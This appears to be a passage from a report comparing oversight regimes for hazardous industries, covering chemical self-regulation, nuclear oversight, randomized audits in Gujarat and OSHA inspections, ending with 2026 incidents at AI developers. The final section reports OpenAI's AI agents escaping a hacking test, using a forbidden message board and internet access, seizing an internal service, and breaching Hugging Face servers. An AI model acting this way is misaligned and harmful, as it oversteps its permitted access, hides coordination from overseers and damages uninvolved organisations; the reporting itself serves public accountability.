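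Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief outside investigators can easily share something a manager thinks should have stayed private, and a company that finds the employee troublesome may then treat the mistake more harshly. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, which could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But it made the accusation, investigated it and decided the punishment itself, and it has not published the evidence. Even if it was right, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe.

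The reason for the dismissals also matters legally. California's new law probably does not protect contacts with METR, because METR is not a public authority. It does protect warnings to managers about a catastrophic risk, so Korbak would have a stronger claim if he could show that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. In a lawsuit, a court could order OpenAI to produce its internal messages about the dismissals, as a court did with DuPont's files on PFOA.

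## Statistical comparisons of industry self-regulation and plant ownership

Court files and insiders' accounts mostly describe companies that got into trouble. To find out whether a control makes an ordinary plant safer, researchers have to compare many plants, including those that nobody has sued. They have made such comparisons for Responsible Care, the code that American chemical companies adopted after the Bhopal disaster, and for American nuclear reactors that changed owners around 2000.

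### Responsible Care

In the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless firms also hurt careful ones. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The association's roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals.

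The programme had ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies which procedures to have but set no targets for results. For example, one code required continuing cuts in waste without saying how large they should be, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far rival firms can punish one another.

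*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how campaigners tested the Responsible Care programme. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group asked 192 member plants nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other members in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the exercise two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information. From 2005 the association required third-party audits, and every member had to be certified by the end of 2007 and recertified every three years.

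Self-selection could bias a comparison of members with non-members in either direction. A useless programme would look effective if careful firms were keener to join. Firms with poor records might instead join so that they could claim after an accident to have followed accepted practice, which could make a useful programme look ineffective.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, using data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

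The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members. Their plants also polluted more than expected for their size and type. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record at other times, but few companies joined or left after 1990, so this comparison relied on little data. Neither comparison found that members improved faster.

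The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Companies outside Responsible Care cut emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by directing outside pressure at the companies that had not joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection more directly. They studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001 and used instruments, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but don't otherwise affect the outcome being studied. One set of instruments came from the firm's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible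 Care costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. Joining also commits Dow's plant in Louisiana, which the pressure in New Jersey does not affect. If the Louisiana plant then pollutes more or less than similar plants owned by non-members, membership is probably the reason.

On average, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from joining was equal to more than three years of that decline.

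These instruments are reasonable but not perfect. Dow might use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its operations in Louisiana, but this would make membership look better than it was, so it can't explain why members did worse. A second set of instruments, which included whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began, is more doubtful because long-standing members may have had older plants that were harder to clean up.

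The size of the increase also depends on the method. The earlier draft used 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no reduction among members, and an increase of 7% to 9% in only some versions of the analysis. Together, the two studies are good evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution in its first decade, but weaker evidence that it increased it.

### Whether members had fewer accidents

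The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But after correcting for which firms joined, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

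The correction depends mainly on one instrumental variable, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consists of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already requires plants to control these pollutants, so a firm that emits a lot of them gives up little by promising to pollute less and can gain good publicity by joining. Plants usually control them by burning or absorbing gases before release, which has little to do with preventing falls or explosions.

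Li and colleagues used the same instrument but expected it to have the opposite effect, because firms already paying for these controls might not want the cost of another programme. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data such firms were clearly more likely to join, so the instrument predicts membership. Whether it has no other connection with accidents is less certain. A company that rebuilds part of a plant to capture its fumes might replace some worn pipes at the same time, and the resulting reduction in accidents would be wrongly attributed to Responsible Care.

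The detailed estimates, from the presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give another reason for caution. They are yearly accidents for every 100 plants belonging to members:

| Type of accident | Estimate without Responsible Care | Estimate with it |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Fires, explosions, leaks and accidents linked to breaches of the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 |
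| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The first row implies that without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members had. That is possible if the most dangerous plants joined, but the gap is very large. The second row can't be right, because its rate is higher than the first row's even though the first row includes all of its accidents. These problems probably arise because the estimates are very imprecise. The first two reductions are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant.

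Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used matching, which compares members' plants with non-members' plants that have similar measured characteristics. This gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, or a little under 30%. Matching can't adjust for unmeasured differences, but the smaller figure seems more believable. They estimate that even this reduction would save about $180 million a year.

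The third-party audits seem to have made no further difference. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change after 2005 at members' plants with the change at non-members' plants, which removes any trend that affected both groups. They found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

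The researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect, because serious accidents are rare. Their 2014 draft used a somewhat different sample with 150 accidents in 16 years, about 55 of them at members' plants. At that rate, members would have had about 21 accidents in the six years after 2005, and that number could easily have been five higher or lower by chance. The trade association also refused to tell the researchers which companies had been members from 2002 to 2004, so they had to infer membership in those years from the lists for 2001 and 2005.

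### Why the results differ

The findings on pollution and accidents are compatible because the two kinds of harm cost companies different amounts. An explosion stops production, destroys equipment and raises insurance premiums, so a company benefits from preventing it. Much of the damage from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours, and in the 1990s the law did not limit several of the chemicals on the register. Preventing accidents can also be fairly cheap. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think Responsible Care worked mainly by making senior managers pay attention, since chief executives had to sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually also meant buying new equipment.

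Timing may explain why the later study of accidents found no significant effect. Li and colleagues also tested membership itself between 1995 and 2010, with the same result. They suggest that members improved early and the rest of the industry then caught up, probably helped by federal rules on preventing chemical accidents introduced in 1992. If so, companies had already made most of the easy improvements before the audits began. Li and colleagues cite other research in which members cut pollution by more than non-members after certification began, which suggests that outside checks matter most where a company has little reason of its own to improve.

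This explanation fits all the results, but so does the simpler one that the instrument in the first accident study was flawed and Responsible Care never had much effect on accidents. None of the studies can show whether it prevented a disaster like Bhopal.

Responsible Care did apparently protect its members' reputations. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after Bhopal, and less after Responsible Care began. If a scheme reassures investors and the public whether or not emissions fall, its members have less reason to reduce them.

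### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry also began to regulate itself after a disaster, but it gave its self-regulatory organisation much more power. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the reactor's core melted after a relief valve stuck open. The same type of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the cooling water by mistake but corrected the problem in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

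After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that obeying government rules was not enough and that the industry should set and enforce higher standards itself. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. The companies had learned from the accident how much they depended on one another. Barnett and King quote INPO's first chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

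The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from that remark. The book is the most detailed study of INPO and draws heavily on interviews with people in the industry. INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for roughly two weeks, about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies, who watch the operators and maintenance crews at work and can recognise bad habits that written rules would not cover. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

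The public does not see these ratings. At a private meeting each year, INPO's president showed the chief executives every plant's score beside its company's name. Nobody wanted to be at the bottom of the list, and executives with good scores had a strong reason to pressure the worst performers, because another accident could close their own plants too.

The ratings also affect insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies own jointly, covers damage to their plants. It requires the companies to belong to INPO and charges less for plants with good ratings. INPO's teams can judge fairly well how a plant trains its operators, so they give the insurer information it could hardly collect on its own.

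Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more willing to talk openly to the teams, but it prevents the plant's neighbours from checking INPO's work. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for some of INPO's safety reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to keep them secret, partly because companies might stop volunteering such reports if they became public.

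INPO can't close a plant, and Rees's account of Peach Bottom shows how much this limits its influence. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its president had repeatedly pressed executives at the owner, Philadelphia Electric, with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators were sleeping on duty. Early in 1988, with the plant still closed and losing money, INPO told the company's directors that their recovery plan was inadequate and that management was the problem. Philadelphia Electric's chief executive and its president soon left, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

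Pressure from other executives failed for years, then worked once the regulator had made it very expensive for Philadelphia Electric to ignore. Rees called this regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care had no regulator in this role, and its association knew less about what its members were doing than INPO did.

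It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in American reactors' reliability was due to INPO. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by 1990, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every company joined INPO at about the same time, which left no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly because it avoids this problem. The best evidence for INPO is therefore Rees's description of how it worked, which relies on people who had reason to be proud of it.

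INPO has also missed serious dangers. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had been growing for years, and INPO and the regulator had missed it during several rounds of visits and inspections.

### Why the oil industry was different

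The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster wanted oil companies to create a safety organisation of their own. It used INPO as its main example. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, the commission also recommended Responsible Care as a model, partly because companies know more about their technology than regulators do. But it recognised that the oil industry lacked several conditions that had helped INPO.

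In 1979 most nuclear power companies were local monopolies selling electricity at prices set by the states, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a reactor. Oil companies compete for leases and contracts, and they regard much of their drilling technology as a trade secret. They also worry that close cooperation could break competition law. Companies in the oil industry are harder to compare on a single scale, because they include large producers, small producers and many contractors, and because wells differ more than reactors do.

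The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, already wrote safety standards. The commission thought it unsuitable because it also lobbied for the industry and had long resisted stricter regulation. The offshore regulator was too weak to be a convincing threat. BP largely insured itself, so no outside insurer could charge it more for poor safety.

The commission concluded that self-regulation could supplement a stronger government regulator but not replace it. It also wanted the new safety organisation to be independent of industry lobbyists. In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil and gas companies.

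### Reactors that changed owners

Researchers have also studied whether it matters who owns a dangerous plant. Around 2000, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and power companies sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. Regulators had based the old owners' prices on their costs, so those owners recovered most of what they spent however well the reactor ran. The new owners sold power at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. Some critics feared they would neglect safety to save money.

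Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold and at those that were not. She looked at fires, unplanned power changes that indicated a fault, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. Safety improved on these measures after the sales, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

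Other economists estimated that the reactors' output also rose by about 10 percentage points, and Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed an increase using more years of data. Hausman's explanation is that safer operation was also more profitable. An independent producer loses a month of revenue when a fault shuts a reactor for a month, so it has a good reason to maintain its equipment.

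The improvement in safety is less certain than the increase in output. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in the data and the method. The effect of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. The result is fragile because it depends on two years, but Lei and Tsai did not show that the sales made reactors more dangerous, and their paper does not cover Hausman's evidence on fires or radiation exposure. Both sides agree that there is no sign of the decline in safety that critics had predicted.

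American reactors may also be a favourable case, because *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) found that similar market reforms affected reactors' reliability very differently across countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. The American sales were also mostly from one kind of private owner to another, so they don't test Ramseyer's claim that a state would be no more careful than a company.

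The studies also do not measure the chance of a meltdown. An owner loses money when a small fault stops the reactor, but also when it shuts the reactor down as a precaution to look for a hidden fault. In late 2001 the regulator's staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could inspect the reactor lid. The company negotiated a delay until February, and workers found a hole in the lid only after the reactor had shut down.

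Hausman thinks her result depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants. Without one, an owner would lose much less by letting safety slip, and the law would still limit what it had to pay after a catastrophe. She also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because it has little future profit to protect. Her data come from years when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence was fairly secure, before a president dismissed one of its members.

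## Field experiments on audits, inspections and publicity

The studies of Responsible Care and of the reactor sales had to account for companies choosing whether to join or sell. Lotteries remove that problem, and regulators in India and the United States have used them to assign audits and inspections. An American rule about press releases unintentionally had much the same effect.

### The auditors of Gujarat

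In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

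The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. It required audit teams to have qualified staff and to get a new certificate every two years, and it barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But by 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (around $800), yet plants said they paid 24,000 on average. Some people in the trade said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000, which would hardly have covered all the measurements.

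Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to a sample of plants, unannounced and soon after the auditor's visit, to measure the same pollutants at the same points. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did.

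The auditors had also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the engineers' readings would have bunched there too. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. Auditors had no reason to hide this from the regulator, so many had probably measured nothing and written down a number that would not attract attention.

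### What the reform changed

The new system had four elements:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor went to which plant. A plant could no longer shop around for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
- **Payment from a common pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a fund that the researchers had raised. This covered the cost of doing the work, and it did not depend on what the auditor found.
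- **Re-checks.** Engineers from the independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the engineers would visit.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

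Auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the legal limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some cheating continued, since auditors in the new system still reported particulate readings just under the limit at 39% of plants, while re-checks found such readings at 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the reform than at their other clients. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors or on the extra income making auditors more honest in general.

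About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The number of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were still over the limit afterwards. This is consistent with how the regulator punished violations, which gave moderately dirty plants little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's electricity, in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

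The average is sensitive to a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell by almost half, to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine because the same plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also bad. That is a fair defence, but the size of the effect on pollution is still much less certain than the effect on the auditors' honesty.

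### Which element deserves the credit

The experiment cannot show which part mattered most, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately.

Pay for accuracy started a year after the other three reforms, which provides some indirect evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year as they cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants at the start of the second year. The plants are unlikely to have become dirtier at exactly that moment, so the auditors were probably reporting more truthfully to earn the bonus. But something else could have changed at the same time, and the bonus may do little without the other three reforms.

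The first three elements had raised reported pollution from the first season, before there was any bonus. The researchers also found tentative signs that the re-checks mattered. When the engineers had recently re-checked an auditor's work at plants under the old system, the auditor then reported more accurately at such plants.

Each of the first three elements would probably have been weak alone. Without re-checks, auditors would have been paid the higher fee even if they never visited the plant, and a plant could still have bribed an auditor assigned at random. If plants had kept the right to choose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still have won business, whatever the re-checks found. The safest conclusion is that an auditor needs both independence from the client and some risk of exposure.

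The arrangement also relied on the regulator sometimes punishing plants. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. If the regulator had never punished anyone, accurate reports would have given the plants no reason to spend money on treatment.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 and brought benefits of about $7,300 per plant, but they left out part of what plants spent on reducing pollution. In March 2015 the regulator introduced software across the state that assigns auditors at random, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. The regulator also adopted a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. It is unclear whether auditors would stay honest for longer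 than two years, because the people doing the re-checks could eventually start colluding with them.

In every audit market the researchers knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. This may be one reason why outside certification had no detectable effect on accidents at American chemical companies. The question of who pays the auditor also arises for audits of AI developers.

### Why extra inspections in Gujarat changed so little

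The same researchers ran a second trial at the same time with the pollution board, which also inspected plants itself. The board doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants, with the extra visits also assigned at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly. In an earlier draft, the researchers reported that the board issued far more citations but was no more likely to impose costly penalties, and that average emissions did not fall significantly.

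The problem seems to have been that the extra inspections went to plants chosen at random. When the board chose which plants to visit, it concentrated on those it suspected most. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, and the board seldom took serious action against other plants. A plant polluting at one and a half times the limit could therefore receive twice as many visits and still have little reason to pollute less.

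The researchers then modelled how the board chose its targets, using the trial results to estimate the model's main quantities. In the model, an inspection that the board assigned itself reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. This figure is simulated, so it depends on the model being roughly right about how plants respond. The researchers also found from the model that the board used its information about who was polluting skilfully, but that the information was poor, so better measurement would reduce emissions further.

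Randomness helped in the audit trial because plants could no longer choose their auditors to avoid scrutiny. It hurt in this trial because officials had been choosing which plants to inspect, and had used that choice to find the worst offenders. If a corrupt regulator had used the same freedom to protect its friends, random inspections would have looked much better.

A later experiment in Surat changed the penalty instead. Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande, Nicholas Ryan and Anant Sudarshan worked with the same regulator to set up a market in which plants needed a permit for each unit of particulates they emitted. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025) reported that plants randomly assigned to the market emitted 20% to 30% less than those under the old rules. Both groups had instruments that measured their smoke continuously, so better monitoring does not explain the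 difference. Every extra unit of pollution cost plants in the market money, so even a moderately dirty plant had a reason to clean up.

### Safety inspections in California

Inspections of American workplaces are a useful comparison because injuries, unlike soot, cost the employer money directly. The effect of these inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint. Inspections can look harmful because such workplaces already have high injury rates. They can also look helpful, since injury rates tend to fall after a bad year even if nobody visits.

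Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 others that had been eligible. They matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region, choosing the most similar in size where they could. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

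The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs. Levine (2012) told a congressional hearing that the improvement lasted at least five years. His team counted injuries from workers' insurance claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the regulator, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. Injuries can then seem to rise when only the record-keeping has improved.

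The study found no sign that safety inspections destroy jobs, a common complaint from employers. Employment was 2.7% higher at the inspected firms, with a range from 0.5% lower to 5.8% higher, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The estimate for sales was less precise and could not rule out a fall of 8%.

A review by the U.S. Department of Labor rated the study's evidence as moderate, below the clinical-trial standard that Levine claimed for it. The regulator had chosen firms for inspection by lottery, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they had to build their own comparison group by careful matching. Inspectors also had some discretion about which of the chosen firms to visit, and the comparison group may have included firms that they had skipped. The reviewers still had some confidence in the result, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends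 before the inspections.

### The federal lottery

The same three economists later studied a programme where they did know which workplaces had not been picked in the lottery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, kept a list of workplaces with especially high injury rates, typically two to four times the national average. It did not have the resources to inspect them all, so it often chose which to inspect by lottery, as *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains. The final study covered 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010, mostly factories, warehouses, transport firms and nursing homes.

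Workplaces that OSHA chose in the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those it did not choose, over the year of the lottery and the next three, according to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the study. OSHA inspected about 80% of the chosen workplaces in that time. If the whole effect came from the inspected workplaces, each inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The study found no effect on the workplaces' sales, jobs or survival.

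The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a much larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The extra year explains little of the difference, because the first estimate is 0.2 injuries prevented a year and the second is nearly 0.5.

Part of the gap probably comes from the comparison group. Within the next three years, OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which makes the inspections look less effective than they were. Winning the lottery therefore raised the chance of an inspection by about 56 percentage points, not 80. Dividing the 3% effect by 0.56 gives a little over 5%, so the rest of the gap must come from other differences between the two analyses.

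The 4% figure should not be discounted for being the less exciting of the two, because the researchers committed to that method before they saw the results. It may still be too low, because OSHA's injury data come from employers' logs, which inspections can make more complete. The California team had avoided such logs for that reason.

The federal and Californian results are compatible, since both 4% and 9% fall within the range of the California estimate. Together, they suggest that a random inspection prevents a small but worthwhile share of injuries. A federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so even if each one prevented 0.8 serious injuries, the government spent roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented, excluding employers' spending on safety.

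OSHA could also have chosen its targets better. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that sending inspectors there could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's own choices did. Visiting the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many. This fits the Gujarat result that where an inspector chooses to go matters a great deal. But the researchers could estimate this only because OSHA had inspected some workplaces at random, so a regulator that targets every visit loses its best way of finding out whether its targeting works.

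### One press release and 210 inspections

All these studies measure how an inspection affects the inspected workplace. Levine pointed out that they miss the effect on other employers, who may take more care because they might be inspected next. Matthew Johnson, who worked on both American inspection studies, looked at those other employers in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020).

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases, mostly to local newspapers and the trade press, about workplaces that had committed serious safety violations. It generally issued one when the penalty reached a threshold, usually $40,000. A factory facing a penalty of $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one facing $39,000, but only the first was likely to get a press release. If neighbouring employers behaved differently after the first kind of case than after the second, publicity was the likely reason. This comparison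 works as long as inspectors did not raise particular penalties above the threshold to make an example of the employer.

When OSHA later inspected other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the penalised one, it found 73% fewer violations if the penalty had been just large enough for a press release than if it had been just too small. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

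Despite that ratio, a regulator that publicises violations still needs inspectors. OSHA could publicise a case only after an inspector had visited a workplace, found violations and proposed a large penalty, and the threat to neighbouring workplaces was believable because inspectors might visit them too. The result applies most directly to penalties close to the threshold and is less informative about companies that are already notorious.

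Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly worried that their own workers might demand higher pay or leave if they learned that the job was dangerous. Publicity may therefore work less well where the people at risk lack this bargaining power, as DuPont's neighbours did. Their local newspapers also took the company's side.

### Harms too rare for an experiment

These experiments succeeded because the harms were common. The federal estimates imply about five serious injuries a year at each workplace, or roughly 265,000 across the whole sample over four years. Even with that many, the main result narrowly missed statistical significance. If each of the 13,251 workplaces instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would destroy the surrounding district, there would be about five explosions on average across the sample in four years. If inspections halved the risk at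 the workplaces OSHA chose, the two groups would differ by one or two explosions, which could easily happen by chance.

Fewer injuries don't show that explosions have become less likely either, as BP learned at Texas City. An inspector can reduce injuries by making a factory put guards on its saws, but the guards don't make its pressure vessels less likely to explode.

Known standards were just as important. Gujarat limited particulates to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer could check an auditor's reading by putting the same kind of instrument in the same chimney ten days later. Auditors could not have been paid for accuracy without that second reading. OSHA's penalties and press releases also depended on rules that defined what counted as a violation.

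A regulator of a newer hazard can copy some of these measures more easily than others. It can assign auditors at random and pay them from a common pool even if the disaster it fears has never happened. In a laboratory that alters dangerous viruses, an engineer can retest an air filter to check the auditor's reading, but nobody can safely use a repeat test to check an auditor's estimate of how fast an altered virus would spread through a city.

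## The 2026 incidents at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers test how well their models can hack, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help criminals as easily as defenders. In 2026 some of these tests caused damage when AI agents escaped their test environments and got into the computers of organisations that had not agreed to take part. The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, with published accounts from both companies and from outside researchers.

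### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The two companies had been investigating the same attack, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison,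 2026) highlights that OpenAI's staff then learned Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its role on 21 July and said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. This was true of the activity inside OpenAI's network, and the company credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on Hugging Face's side. But OpenAI did not mention that its staff had seen warning signs since May. It may not have established this by then.

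The warnings came out on 26 August, when the company published a blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
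| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed |
| 19 July | A new alert prompted a wider investigation |
| 20 July | Staff connected the activity with the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, gives much the same account of the delay. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel as finding that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, nearly eight weeks later.

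OpenAI attributes the delay partly to poor communication. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had seen it again in June. Similarly, NASA's most senior officials did not know that engineers had objected to launching Challenger.

OpenAI also gave two versions of how serious the lapse was. In the blog post, it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". The difference may matter in court, since "should" comes much closer to admitting negligence.

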